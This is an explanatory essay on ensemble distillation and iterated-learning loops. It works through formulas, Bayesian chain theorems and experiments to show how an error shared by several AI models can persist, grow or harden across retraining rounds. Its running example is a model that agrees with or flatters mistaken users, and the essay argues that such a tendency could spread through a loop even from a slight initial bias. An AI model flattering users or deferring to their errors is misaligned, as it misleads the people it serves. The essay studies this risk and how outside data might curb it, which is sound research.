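# Ensemble distillation loops and whether they can entrench a shared misalignment

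## What an ensemble distillation loop is and how an error can persist in one

In an ensemble distillation loop, a group of AI models repeatedly trains on its own combined output. In each round, the models answer a set of questions, and a rule combines their answers into one set of training examples. Each model trains on those examples, and the retrained models begin the next round. The method is appealing because nobody has to write or check the answers.

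Combining several models cancels mistakes that differ from model to model, but a mistake that all of them make in the same direction goes into the training examples. That mistake may be a misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue or favour what a model's developers and users do not want. The loop might preserve the misalignment, strengthen it or gradually lose it, and a little arithmetic shows what determines the outcome.

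### Language models, distillation and ensembles

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and writes by choosing one token after another. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) divides its training into three stages. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, mostly scraped from the internet. They then fine-tune it, often on proprietary data, to teach it particular behaviour. Later they update it with more data, which may include text that other models wrote.

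Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. In their method the student learns from the teacher's whole set of probabilities and not just from its top answer. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a picture of a cat to which the teacher assigns 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The student picks up that this animal looks rather like a fox, which the bare label "cat" would not have conveyed. Where true labels exist, the usual training loss has two terms:

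loss = (mismatch with the true label) + λ × (mismatch with the teacher)

The number λ sets how much the teacher influences the student. A biased teacher pulls the student toward wrong targets, and more strongly when λ is larger.

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are combined, and ensembles have served as teachers since the early work on distillation. Hinton and his co-authors trained ten speech-recognition models that differed only in their random starting points, then distilled their averaged predictions into one model. A single model trained normally classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, the ensemble 61.1%, and the distilled model 60.8%. Results for language models are similar. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) distilled eight models into one that was an eighth of their combined size and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Distillation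 should therefore pass on most of what the models in an ensemble have in common, good or bad.

The aggregation rule turns the members' outputs into one training signal. Averaging takes the mean of their probabilities, perhaps giving more weight to members that are reliable on the question. Pooling puts all the outputs into one dataset without reconciling them, and routing sends each question to a single member. Voting keeps the most common answer. In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026), for example, the members vote on every token. These rules treat disagreement quite differently, but if every member gives the same wrong answer, all four return it.

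### One round of the loop

Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*. Each round starts with a pool of models and a set of instructions. The models produce one joint response to each instruction under a fixed rule, and these instruction-response pairs form a training set. The loop then fine-tunes each model separately on that set. The retrained models form the pool for the next round.

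Feng and colleagues ran three rounds, and their main pools held three models each. They tried combining the models by routing, by averaging next-token probabilities, by debate (the models read each other's answers and revise their own) and by merging their internal weights. Across 15 tasks, the individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the combined system by 14.9%. The researchers also worried that models trained on identical responses would grow alike, so one variant mixed the joint responses with equal parts of the strongest model's output and each model's own. This variant beat the plain version by 4.67% on average.

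Problems that neither any single model nor the combined system could solve also became rarer over the rounds. This does not show that loops cure common failures by themselves, for two reasons. First, models that fail on the same problem don't necessarily make the same error. Three models can give three different wrong answers, and a good combination may still sort those out. Second, the loop used outside information, because Feng and colleagues kept whichever version scored best on a development set. Other designs use less. In *Be My Tutor* (2026), two models take turns giving each other feedback over several rounds with no external teacher, though they start from training sets in two subject areas.

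### Shared and private errors

Suppose each member's answer is a number, and its error is a shared part *b* plus a private part that varies independently from member to member. Let *b* be 0.5 and let the private part have a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging independent errors divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of members, so with 16 members the private part's standard deviation falls to 0.4/√16 = 0.1. The shared part is the same in all 16 answers, so averaging leaves it at 0.5.

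One member has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and the average of sixteen members has 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. Adding more members cannot reduce the error below 0.25.

Real errors rarely split so cleanly. The general formula, which Ueda and Nakano published in 1996 and *DICE* (2021) restates for ensembles of neural networks, has a term for the in-between case:

expected squared error = bias² + variance/*M* + (1 − 1/*M*) × covariance

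Here *M* is the number of members, and the covariance measures how much their deviations vary together. If the private parts in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the covariance would be 0.08, and the average of 16 members would have a spread of about 0.29, nearly three times the 0.1 it would have if they were independent. Partly shared errors therefore also limit how far adding members can reduce the spread.

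Experiments show the same pattern. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, split an ensemble's expected loss into average bias plus average variance minus diversity, where diversity measures how much the members disagree. When they added decision trees to an ensemble trained on Californian housing data, bias and variance stayed constant, and all of the improvement came from diversity. Kim and colleagues trained language models that differed only in random seed, and found that the ensemble's loss above a fixed floor shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of members. With the best settings the floor was 3.27, but they estimate that unlimited data and computing power would bring the loss to between 1.89 and 1.96. Much of that difference is plausibly shared error, since every member was the same size and was trained on the same 200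 million tokens, and adding members does not add new text.

Some arguments for training models on their own consensus assume that the models' shared bias, *b*, is zero. In *Wisdom of the Crowd*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models on their weighted vote and offered a proof that the combined answer approaches the truth as the group grows. The proof assumes that, because the models come from different developers, their biases are independent and average zero.

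A loop also creates shared error. Once all 16 members have trained on their average, they all inherit its leftover private error of about 0.1, so chance error from one round becomes common to the group. After that, the members can correct each other less. *Augur* (2026), which uses language models as judges, includes a proposition that when several students of one teacher vote, the gain from voting vanishes as they copy the teacher more faithfully, however many vote. In its experiments, fidelity to the teacher rose from 10% to 70% over successive rounds of fine-tuning, without a corresponding change in accuracy.

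### How a shared error moves from round to round

Now follow *b* over many rounds, leaving aside the small leftover from averaging. In each round the training target is a mixture. A weight of 1 − *w* falls on the group's combined output, which carries the error *b*. The remaining weight *w* falls on outside data, with an error *c* of their own. The error of the target is then (1 − *w*)*b* + *wc*. The training method may add something too. A learner bias is what a method favours whatever the data say (for a learner that follows Bayes' rule, it is the prior), and *d* stands for the push it gives in each round. Altogether:

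***b*(next) = (1 − *w*)*b* + *wc* + *d***

A student flexible enough to minimise the two-term distillation loss exactly learns the same mixture: (label + λ × teacher's output) / (1 + λ). The label's weight, *w*, is therefore 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.1 when λ is 9. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, likewise describe each round's training data as a weighted mixture of human data and model output.

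A fixed point is a state that a further round leaves unchanged. Setting *b*(next) equal to *b* gives, for any *w* above zero,

***b* = *c* + *d*/*w***

and each round multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − *w*. Starting from *b* = 0.5:

| Outside weight *w* | Learner bias *d* | Outside error *c* | *b* after ten rounds | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.02 | – | 0.70 | grows without limit |
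| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | about 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With no outside data and no learner bias, every value of *b* is a neutral fixed point, meaning that the loop neither undoes a small push nor enlarges it. A group that starts at 0.5, for example, stays there. Because nothing pulls the group back, random residues accumulate. If each round leaves an independent random residue of 0.1, the typical displacement after ten rounds is 0.1 × √10, or about 0.3, in either direction.

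A learner bias of 0.02 would be hard to notice in a single round, but in a closed loop it raises the error from 0.5 to 0.7 in ten rounds, and the error keeps growing. If outside data are included with a weight *w* of only 0.1, the error instead falls to about 0.30 in ten rounds and settles at 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. This value is an attracting fixed point, meaning that the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. The error does not reach zero because the learner bias adds to it in every round. If *w* were 0.02, the fixed point would be 1.0, twice the error the group started with.

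The last row of the table has as much outside data as the row above it but shows no improvement. Those data carry an error of 0.3 in the same direction, and the learner bias makes up the remaining 0.2. An outside anchor is therefore defined as information entering each round that the members did not produce and whose errors differ from theirs. Text from another model that learned from the same sources might not meet the second condition, because its errors could match the members' errors.

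Vu and colleagues analyse a fuller version, also linear, with several models and many parameters. For regression models, they prove that the average error of every model tends to zero if the mixture keeps including some real data and certain conditions on the data hold. Their real data all come from one true relationship, which amounts to setting *c* to zero.

### Three meanings of entrenchment

"Entrenches" can mean that a loop makes a shared error persist, grow, or become harder to remove. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

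Persistence is the weakest of them and requires only faithful copying, though Xie and Hu treat it as an open question whether behavioural traits survive several rounds of distillation. For an error to grow, something must increase it in every round, such as a learner bias or an aggregation rule that exaggerates the majority's leaning. An error can also grow and then level off if an anchor holds it at a fixed point above its starting value.

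With a constant *w* of 0.1, the distance to the fixed point halves in about 6.6 rounds whether the error is new or a hundred rounds old, so errors do not harden with age in this formula. An old error would resist correction more than a new one only if the outside data lost influence over the rounds. If *w* fell to 0.05, for example, the halving time would rise to about 13.5 rounds. Growing confidence could cause such a loss of influence. Fang and colleagues warn that a model learning from its own earlier predictions can recycle early mistakes and become overconfident in them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) similarly proposes that a feedback loop between people and chatbots leads a population to false beliefs that are then "hard to change with opposing evidence". That hypothesis concerns human users and applies to groups of models only by analogy.

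### What the formula leaves out

This account simplifies by representing a model's behaviour across countless situations with one number, treating *d* as constant, and assuming that the students copy their target perfectly apart from *d*. It does not describe voting well, because a vote can switch abruptly from one answer to another, while an average would change gradually. The weight *w* measures the influence of outside data on the result, which may differ from their share of the training set.

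The largest gap concerns values, for which a loop could have almost no anchor even if its anchor for arithmetic is strong. For a factual error, *b* is the distance from a correct answer that someone can in principle look up. Yuan and colleagues note that automatic checking works in areas with clear criteria for correctness, such as mathematics and programming. There may be no answer key for values, such as how far a model should flatter its users or defer to a user who is wrong, so somebody has to decide what counts as zero. The people or models that supply the outside judgement may also favour flattery, which would make *c* large in that direction.

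## How a chain of Bayesian learners drifts to its prior

The previous section treated the learner bias *d* as a constant push of unknown origin. Research on how languages change gives it a more exact form. Children learn a language from people who learned it the same way, a process researchers call iterated learning. The first learner sees some data and infers a hypothesis about what produced them. It then produces new data from that hypothesis, and the second learner sees only those data. The chain continues like this, much like a distillation loop with one member.

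A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. These new probabilities are the posterior. A learner that samples from the posterior picks one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved that if every learner in the chain does this, the probability that a learner far enough down the chain holds a given hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner knew.

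### Why the chain ends at the prior

The core of the proof is short. Suppose that at some point in the chain each hypothesis *h* has exactly its prior probability, P(*h*), of being the one the learner holds. Summing over all the data *d* that this learner might produce, the next learner holds *h* with probability

**Σ P(*h*|*d*) P(*d*) = Σ P(*d*|*h*) P(*h*) = P(*h*)**

The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible data under *h* add up to one. The prior is therefore a fixed point. The chain also converges to the prior from any starting point, as long as it can get from every hypothesis to every other and does not just cycle between them. If learners pass on data that fit only one hypothesis, the chain keeps its first hypothesis forever.

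Iterated learning works like a Gibbs sampler, a statistical method that draws pairs of values from a joint distribution by repeatedly redrawing each value given the other. In iterated learning, the pair is a hypothesis *h* and some data *d*. Each learner draws a hypothesis given the data it receives, then produces data for the next learner given that hypothesis. The joint distribution that fits both steps is P(*d*|*h*)P(*h*), and its marginal distribution over hypotheses is the prior, P(*h*). Informally, the chain drifts to the prior because every learner applies it, while the first learner's data enter only once.

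### An example with two hypotheses

Let A be the habit of agreeing with a mistaken user and B the habit of correcting one. Every learner has a prior of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Each sees one example of its teacher's behaviour, which matches the teacher's habit 90% of the time.

A learner that sees an example of agreement compares 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 with 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so its posterior for A is 0.54/0.58, or 0.931. After an example of correction, the posterior for A is 0.06/0.42, or 0.143. A learner whose teacher holds A therefore ends up with A with probability 0.9 × 0.931 + 0.1 × 0.143 = 0.852. If the teacher holds B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.931 + 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.222. Writing *p* for the chance that the current learner holds A:

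***p*(next) = 0.852*p* + 0.222(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.63*p* + 0.37 × 0.6**

This has the same form as the formula for *b* in the previous section, with the prior in place of the outside data and a weight of 0.37. But the prior is not an outside anchor, because every learner shares it.

| Generations after the first learner | Chance of A if the first learner held A | Chance of A if the first learner held B |
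|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Starting the chain with a model that corrects its users therefore delays the drift by only a few generations. Conversely, if the prior for A were 0.01, a chain that started with A would lose the habit in about 99% of cases. Errors in the first data fade unless the prior favours them, in which case they return even after someone removes them from the data.

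Giving each learner more data slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. With three examples per generation, the distance to 0.6 halves every 6.3 generations, compared with every 1.5 for a single example. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that the drift can be stopped if the amount of data grows with the logarithm of the generation number. In this example, by their formula, a chain that started with B stays at B with 95% probability if learners see 29 examples in the first generation, 58 in the hundredth and 87 in the ten-thousandth. That is a modest amount of data, but it only preserves what the chain started with, including any error, because each learner's data still come from the previous learner.

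### Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis

A learner might instead always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the example, such a learner adopts whichever habit it sees, because the posterior probability of A is 0.931 after seeing A and 0.143 after seeing B. A switch from A to B is then as likely as a switch from B to A, so the long-run share of A is 0.5, even though the prior favors A.

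If the example matches the teacher's habit only 55% of the time, the posterior for A is 0.27/0.49, or 0.55, even after an example of correction. Every learner therefore picks A whatever it sees, so the chain moves to A in one generation and stays there. Learners that sample from the posterior would still end at a 0.6 probability of A.

A maximising learner follows either the prior or the evidence, whichever is stronger, and ignores the other. The chain therefore flattens the prior when the evidence is clear and exaggerates it when the evidence is weak. Griffiths and Kalish also consider observations that fit both hypotheses equally well. If half of the observations are ambiguous in this way and the rest are wrong 5% of the time, their formula gives the favoured hypothesis a long-run share of 95%. The share is the same for a prior of 0.51 as for one of 0.94, because the prior only decides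 the ambiguous cases.

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found a stronger case in a model of grammar. Each language in the model assigns four meanings to any of four classes, and it is fully regular if all four meanings share a class. The prior makes a fully regular language only 1.7 times as probable as a fully irregular one, and it gives the four fully regular languages a combined probability of 2.3%. When maximising learners each saw ten examples, the long-run share of those four languages was 58%, and with three examples it was 84%. Dowman and colleagues note that the strength of the bias often made no difference, and that how the prior ranked the languages mattered most.

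This makes it hard to infer the strength of an initial bias from what a loop produces. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a near-universal feature of languages need not reflect a strong constraint in the mind. By the same reasoning, a loop of models that ends up flattering everybody might have started with a preference for flattery too slight to show up in an ordinary test.

The theory alone doesn't settle which kind of learner a neural network is. Griffiths and Kalish mention that gradient descent, the usual training method, can be read as a form of maximising. But their result for sampling also covers the data from learners that average their predictions over all hypotheses, and a language model's output probabilities look more like those averaged predictions.

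### Chains of people

Chazelle and Wang describe a 1932 demonstration in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed someone a picture of an owl and asked them to draw it from memory. The next person saw that drawing and did the same. After twenty steps the owl had become a cat. This suggests that the drawings drifted toward people's prior, but nobody had measured that prior beforehand.

A later experiment, published in 2007, used the known bias that people learn rising straight lines most easily. The 288 students, arranged in 32 chains of nine, learned how the height of one bar depended on the length of another. Each student trained on 50 examples and then predicted 50 heights without feedback, and those predictions became the next student's training examples. The first student in each chain trained on a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs.

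Twenty-eight of the 32 chains arrived at a rising line, usually within a few generations. Eight of them had started with one, so the stronger evidence is that 20 of the other 24 changed to one. Three chains settled on a falling line, and one had not settled by the end. We would expect such exceptions from a prior that puts most of its probability on rising lines and a little on falling ones, but 32 chains are too few to check the exact proportions.

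### Chains of language models

Most of the first tests on language models, in 2024, kept the models' weights fixed and had them learn from examples in the prompt. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) told GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked it to estimate the coin's chance of heads. They then simulated ten flips of a coin with that chance and used the results in the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps from starting values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Most of the estimates ended near 0 or 1, as people's do in similar chains. In another task, about the strength of causes, the prior they recovered predicted GPT-4's separate judgements only a little better than a flat prior did. The correlations were 0.86 against 0.85 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 against 0.72 for causes that prevent one.

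In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues introduced a bias into a chain of language models. Each model had to work out which of several objects switched on a light, using examples written by the previous model. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The instruction was irrelevant to the puzzle, but it made the models initially favour rules in which the screen was "off". Over the generations these rules came to dominate, and did so more easily when the examples carried little information.

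Ren and colleagues then tried to correct the chain by testing each proposed rule against eight original examples. With an older version of GPT-3.5, the final rule explained 4.8 of the eight on average without any check, 7.0 when the model checked itself and 7.7 when an outside program did the checking. The outside check did not remove the planted bias, because the eight examples fitted a rule with the bias just as well as one without it. The final rule had the screen "off" in 70% of the unchecked runs and 80% of the externally checked ones, and the outside check did not make this rarer in any of the four models tested. The researchers wanted the bias to grow in this experiment, but an unwanted one would have passed the same check.

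They also ran one test that changed the model's weights. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each question, a second model acted as judge and ranked them for helpfulness, and training favoured the best over the worst. The answers grew longer with each round, but less so when the judge was told to prefer concise ones. The judge may also have been biased towards long answers, so this test does not isolate the learner's own bias.

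*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) came closest to a real chain of trained models. The researchers used two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, for ten generations. In each generation the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on them, so every learner started from the same place, as in the theorem. They kept all the text in one condition, a random 70% in another, and the 70% that a larger model scored highest in a third. The scores measured whether a reader could answer questions about a passage, follow it without finding contradictions, and summarise it.

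Their main measure was compositionality, here the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. For LLaMA-2 it went as follows:

| Condition | Starting text | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| No filter, artificially regular starting text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Random filter | 0.41 | – | 0.33 |
| Task-based filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

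The two unfiltered chains began 0.11 apart and finished 0.02 apart, which fits the prediction that a chain's starting point loses influence. The score was still falling at the end, so the chains had not yet converged to a prior. The random filter made no detectable difference, so discarding text helps only if the choice of what to discard is informative. The task-based filter maintained compositionality but only slowed the regularization of English verbs. The proportion of regular forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87 without a filter and to 0.71 with it. Like the screen, the filter preserved what it measured but let other biases through, because a passage with "wringed" in place of "wrung" can pass a comprehension test.

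### How far training bias behaves like a prior

Griffiths and Kalish define the prior broadly enough to apply to a neural network. It covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to learn, including the biases of a general-purpose learning algorithm. For a language model, the prior would include the effects of the pretraining text, the architecture and the training method. A misalignment that a base model picked up in pretraining would then be part of the prior of every learner that starts from that model, and cleaning the first round of fine-tuning data would remove it at most temporarily.

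It is unclear whether fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule closely enough for the theorem to apply. Guo and colleagues claim only a structural correspondence and leave that question open, and Zhu and Griffiths warn that networks trained by changing their weights are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Guo and colleagues' results also give a reason for caution. Under their procedure, the base model wrote the first generation's text before any fine-tuning, and that text scored 0.43. If the base model were the whole prior and the learners sampled from their posteriors, later generations should have stayed near 0.43. Instead, their scores rose to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31.

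Something else was therefore acting on the chain. One possible cause is fine-tuning, which may favour regular forms more than the base model does. Another is the text-generation settings, which favoured likely words and cut off the least likely ones, so rare forms became less common before any learner saw them. When the researchers made the models favour likely words more strongly, compositionality peaked at generation 2 instead of 4. In practice, the "prior" of a loop probably includes its text-generation settings, which a developer can change far more easily than pretraining.

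The theorem also assumes that all learners have the same prior, but models from different developers have different priors. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* cites simulations in which learners with different biases took turns in one chain, and the stronger biases came to dominate, though not in an easily predictable way. Adding a model with weaker biases might therefore moderate a loop less than one would hope.

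Finally, many loops keep the same models from one round to the next. In Feng and colleagues' loop, the retrained models go on to the next round. Chazelle and Wang remark that the line experiment fails if one person plays every part, because that person remembers the earlier rounds. Suppose a single ideal Bayesian learner has a prior of 0.6 for A and, in each round, draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, produces an example from it and updates on that example as if it were new evidence. Its belief in A stays at 0.6 on average over many runs, but each run moves towards certainty. In the long run, 60% of such learners become sure of A and 40% become sure of B, even though their examples gave them no new information about which is true.

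Here the error becomes entrenched, meaning harder to remove, which the simple formula for *b* could not produce. At the start, one outside example of correction makes the learner favour B. Once the learner's own output has given it three more examples of agreement than of correction, it assigns A a probability of 99.9%, and it takes four outside examples of correction to make it favour B.

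## Learning from several teachers at once, with and without evidence from the world

Each learner in the previous section had one teacher. In an ensemble distillation loop, every model trains on the combined output of several models, which may disagree, and the outcome depends on how the learner accounts for that disagreement. A learner that treats all its examples as coming from one source can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity, sometimes against its own prior.

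### How one variant takes over

Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, kept the sampling learners of Griffiths and Kalish but let each one learn from several members of the previous generation. The population is infinitely large, and a randomly drawn member produces each example. The learner must still adopt a single language, as though one speaker had produced everything it heard.

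Smith's simplest model has two languages, which can stand for the two habits of the previous section: A for agreeing with a mistaken user and B for correcting one. The prior for A is again 0.6. Each learner sees three examples, and each example matches the habit of the member who produced it 95% of the time. If a share *p* of the population holds A, an example shows agreement with probability 0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), and the next generation's share is

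***p*(next) = Σ P(*k* of the three examples show agreement) × P(A|*k*)**

where *k* runs from 0 to 3. The equation gives these shares for A:

| | Starting at 50% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher each, after ten generations | 53% | 45% |
| One teacher each, long run | 60% | 60% |
| Several teachers each, after ten generations | 90% | 12% |
| Several teachers each, long run | 98% | 3% |

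Both populations move toward the prior when each learner has one teacher, but they end up at opposite extremes when each has several. Suppose a learner sees two examples of agreement and one of correction. Each example multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19 in one direction or the other, so the correction cancels one of the agreements. The prior odds of 1.5 for A then become 1.5 × 19, or 28.5 to 1, although the examples favoured A by only two to one. Because the learner assumes that all the examples come from a single teacher, it treats the odd one as an error. The more common habit therefore tends to spread further in every generation.

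The dividing line for these settings is a starting share of 44.65%, which is below one half because the prior favours A. It is an unstable fixed point, so after a small push in either direction the population keeps moving away from it. In an ensemble of 16 models, the line would fall between seven and eight members. When such a group is evenly split, chance alone typically shifts the count by about two in a generation, so it could decide which habit the group ends up with.

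More data make the takeover more complete. When the two languages start out equally common, A ends up with its prior share of 60% if each learner sees one example, 82% with two and 98% with three. With three examples, A reaches 98% even if its prior is only 0.51. By contrast, scarce data exaggerated the prior for the maximising learners in the previous section. Smith also tried a model with 27 languages, in which some languages that the prior favoured ended up rarer than the ones it favoured least, so an observer couldn't infer even the order of the learners' preferences from the result.

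### Learners that can hold a mixture

The takeover depends on learners having to choose one language. *Iterated Learning of Multiple Languages from Multiple Teachers* (Burkett and Griffiths, 2010) lets them learn several. If the learners expect strongly enough that people around them speak different languages, the prior again shapes the outcome, as it does in a chain where each learner has one teacher.

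A simpler learner shows why. Suppose it estimates how often the group agrees with mistaken users, starting from a prior of 60% that carries as much weight as ten examples. After two examples of agreement and one of correction, its estimate is (6 + 2)/13, or 62%, whereas Smith's learner was 97% sure of A. If it then agrees with mistaken users at the rate it estimated, it doesn't amplify the majority behavior, and the population settles at 60% from any starting point.

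Dediu (2009), in *Genetic biasing through cultural transmission*, simulated something closer to a small ensemble. Each generation had two learners, and both trained on the same pool of examples from the previous generation's pair. Across 931 pairings of different kinds of learner, all but six settled on a shared language. Two maximisers nearly always ended up with a stronger bias than either had alone. A pair with at least one sampler settled near the average of its members' biases. In larger populations spread over a grid of 100 regions, maximisers became indistinguishable from samplers. When every learner in these populations had the same bias, the population ended close to it.

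Dediu could not identify which assumption caused that convergence. The absence of takeovers like Smith's probably has to do with these learners storing the probability of using a feature, which lets them pass on a mixture. Real speech has traits of this kind too. *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (2015) notes that people learning a sound system must learn distributions over continuous quantities, such as the resonant frequencies of a vowel.

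Language models can also represent mixtures. A group of teachers that agrees with mistaken users 60% of the time could in principle teach its students to do so 60% of the time, but only if the loop preserves the proportions. If the loop keeps only the most common answer, the students never see the minority's answers and learn only the majority's.

### When the most confident learners dominate

So far, most of these learners have shared one prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues mixed learners with different priors in the same chain. Each learner still has one teacher, but that teacher may have the same prior or a different one.

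In the first simulation, half the learners expected 67% of sentences to follow a grammatical rule and held that view weakly, as if they had seen three sentences. The other half expected 9% and held that view more strongly, as if they had seen eleven. Each learner received ten sentences and produced ten. The average of the two expectations is 38%, but the chain settled at 27%. A learner whose prior has the weight of *s* examples and who sees *n* new ones moves a fraction *s*/(*s* + *n*) of the way from the data back to its prior. This fraction is 11/21 (52%) for the confident learners and 3/13 (23%) for the others. The average of the two expectations, weighted by these fractions, is 27%.

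In another population, 95% of learners had no preference and 5% were almost certain that the rule always applied. On average, learners expected the rule to apply 52% of the time, but Navarro and colleagues report that they followed it nearly 80% of the time. The weighting formula gives 61% if each learner passes on ten sentences and 78% if each passes on a hundred. Passing on more sentences therefore gives the confident minority more influence, because undecided learners are swayed more by what they hear while confident ones barely change. When all the learners were maximisers, nearly everyone adopted the rule.

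The second simulation has jurors vote in turn, each seeing the previous vote. "Sheep" give the evidence a 60% chance of favouring the plaintiff and treat the previous vote as independent evidence that is right 90% of the time. A long line of sheep votes for the plaintiff 67% of the time, more often than any of them would alone, because they count the same evidence twice: once directly and once through the previous juror's vote. "Goats" ignore the previous vote and back the plaintiff 40% of the time. In an equal mixture of sheep and goats, the overall share of votes for the plaintiff is below 45%, much closer to the goats' figure. Models that read one another's answers could make the sheep's mistake if they learned from the same text and treated agreement as confirmation.

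The third simulation used a non-Bayesian model of how people sort objects into two categories. Mixing the learners barely changed the categories' average coherence, but it substantially changed their sizes and almost erased the differences between learners. It would have been hard to predict which of the two biases mixing would distort.

The simulations in *When extremists win* support a narrower rule than the title suggests. In the fourth simulation, Navarro and colleagues tried six kinds of population in which learners' biases varied continuously. The average belief shifted in only one, where the most extreme learners were also the most confident and had no equally confident opponents on the other side. Extreme views had little effect on the average when they were held weakly or balanced by opposite ones.

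They also asked 320 people who would be prime minister after Australia's 2016 election. Each participant saw a friend's recommendation, drawn at random from two real candidates and two retired politicians. Of the American participants, 60% followed the advice. The Australian participants chose Malcolm Turnbull 58% of the time, largely regardless of the advice they saw. The researchers then built chains by matching each answer to a participant who had received that answer as advice. Chains of Americans alone favoured Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister. Turnbull became the most common answer when only 10–20% of the people in the chain were Australian.

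The stubborn minority happened to know more here, but the same mechanism gives influence to anyone who resists other people's evidence, whatever the reason. In a loop of models, the corresponding property would be how little a member's behaviour changes when it trains on the group's output. If training hardly affected one model's unwanted tendency, and the other models had no firm tendency either way, the average of the members' initial behaviour would understate how strong that tendency would become in the group.

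### Adding observations of the world

None of these populations learns anything new about the world. In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) asked what happens if every learner also makes fresh observations. They found that the outcome depends on what learners pass on, both in mathematical analysis and in experiments with people.

Suppose A and B are now two answers to a factual question, and B is right. Every learner's own prior gives the wrong answer, A, a probability of 0.6. An observation of the world points to the right answer 70% of the time, and an example from a teacher matches the teacher's answer 70% of the time. The learners sample from their posteriors. Working through the cases gives:

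| What each learner receives | Chance that the tenth learner is right | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| One example from the previous learner | 40% | 40% |
| One observation, no teacher | 49% | 49% |
| One example and one observation, mixed together | 49% | 49% |
| The previous learner's posterior and one observation | 84% | 100% |

When each generation passes on only its behaviour, learners return to the prior, as in the single-chain theorem. Adding one observation of the world per generation raises accuracy, but only to the level of a learner with one observation and no teacher. *Cultural evolution with sparse testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) describes the same general result, that social learning brings no long-term benefit when learners cannot tell a teacher's examples from direct observations of the world.

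The teacher may have had good evidence, but each example conveys little of it, because the example is only noisy evidence of one hypothesis that the teacher drew at random from its posterior. The student then applies its own prior again. In the formula for *b* from the first section, this loop has a constant outside weight *w* and a learner bias *d*, so fresh data limit the error but don't remove it.

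If the teacher passes on its whole posterior, the student uses it in place of its own prior. After *n* learners, with observations *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the probability of a hypothesis *h* is

**P(*h*|*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) ∝ P(*h*) × P(*d*₁|*h*) × … × P(*d*ₙ|*h*)**

The prior and each observation appear once, so the last learner is in the same position as one person who made all *n* observations. Enough observations outweigh any prior that gives the truth some probability. In the example, the fiftieth learner is right more than 99% of the time.

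This arrangement corrects a shared error only if the learners receive fresh observations and those observations favour the truth. Without fresh observations, each learner inherits the previous one's beliefs, and the error persists unchanged. If the observations instead favoured A 70% of the time, the same chain would become certain of A, and more quickly, because the prior already favours A.

### Passing on less than a full posterior

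People rarely tell each other everything they believe, so Whalen and colleagues studied chains of people who passed on their conclusions but not how confident they were. Each participant had to work out which of eight blocks were "blickets". They saw two, four or six of the blocks placed on a machine that usually lit up for a blicket, along with the previous participant's verdict on all eight. The study had 927 participants in 45 chains of up to 30 generations.

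The models predicted that when the task was hard and observations were few, accuracy would rise for a few generations and then level off below perfection. The results broadly agreed. With two blocks per person, generations two through six made fewer errors than the first. With four blocks, accuracy on the harder categories improved for about ten generations and then stopped. With six blocks, participants barely needed advice. In the hardest condition, with two blocks and the most complicated category, participants did no better than chance on the blocks they hadn't seen.

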